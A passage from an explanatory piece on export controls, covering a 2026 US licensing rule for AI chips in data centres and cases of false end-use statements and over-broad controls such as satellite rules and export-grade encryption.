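Purpose still matters for one exemption. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, because the government considers them less of a threat. The rule thus uses capacity and the customer's location to decide what needs a licence, then uses purpose to exempt some of it. Purpose had a similar role in the revised instructions for skill-vetter.

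The exemption is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A customer can say it is training a recommender and use the same chips for a language model. To catch this, the data centre would need a way to tell the two jobs apart and have to keep checking.

The new rule also formally removed the January 2025 control on model weights, which the government says it never enforced. As of late 2026, the United States therefore has no separate export category for the weights of advanced models, although the general end-use controls remain. The rule on data centres took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

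### False statements and diverted goods

Many export controls depend on documents in which a buyer says what an item is for and promises not to pass it on. People who want to evade the controls lie in these documents, and several well-known cases show how.

Sellers sometimes lie about what their goods can do. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could help make quieter submarine propellers, but its paperwork described simpler machines that fell outside the controls. A capability test is therefore no safer than a purpose test if officials take the seller's description on trust. However, an inspector can verify a machine's capability by examining it, which is impossible with a buyer's plans.

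Other lies are about the buyer. In July 2025 the US company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, which had bought them under another name. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced guilty pleas in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. The scheme used false paperwork to hide what the chips were and where they were going.

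A buyer's stated purpose may also be partly true. Israel licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments for fighting crime and terrorism. Investigators later found the spyware on the phones of journalists and activists. Police could well have used it against real criminals too, so evidence of legitimate use wouldn't have ruled out the abuse. The United States added NSO to its Entity List in November 2021.

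Regulators can respond to false statements by relying on them less. The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule should stop some buyers who would have lied about the chips' final destination, but honest companies in those countries now need licences too.

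Enforcement has also become a political issue. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

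These cases can't show what share of false statements export control catches (its recall). They include only the false statements that someone discovered, and when one goes undetected, the record of the sale looks the same as that of an honest sale.

### The cost of controlling too much

A government that holds up harmless exports can damage its own industry and sometimes its security. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial communications satellites as munitions, which meant strict controls even on satellites that carried only television and telephone calls. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without US parts, so customers could avoid the rules. Congress allowed looser controls in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the dual-use list the next year. US manufacturers lost market share during the strict period, but foreign competitors were also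 improving, so the controls were probably not the only cause.

Export controls on encryption more clearly harmed security. In the 1990s, US rules allowed companies to export web software freely only if its encryption was weak. Programmers therefore built weak "export-grade" options into browsers and servers, and many of these options remained long after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could force modern connections to use these options and then break the weak encryption.

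The encryption rules were a simple capability test based mainly on key length. The test was easy to apply, but it took no account of purpose, and most people wanted strong encryption to protect ordinary messages and payments. The early intrusion software controls risked a similar mistake because they could have slowed the people who find and repair security flaws. In both cases, those wrongly flagged were largely defenders, so the controls could have made computer systems less secure even if they had also stopped some attackers.
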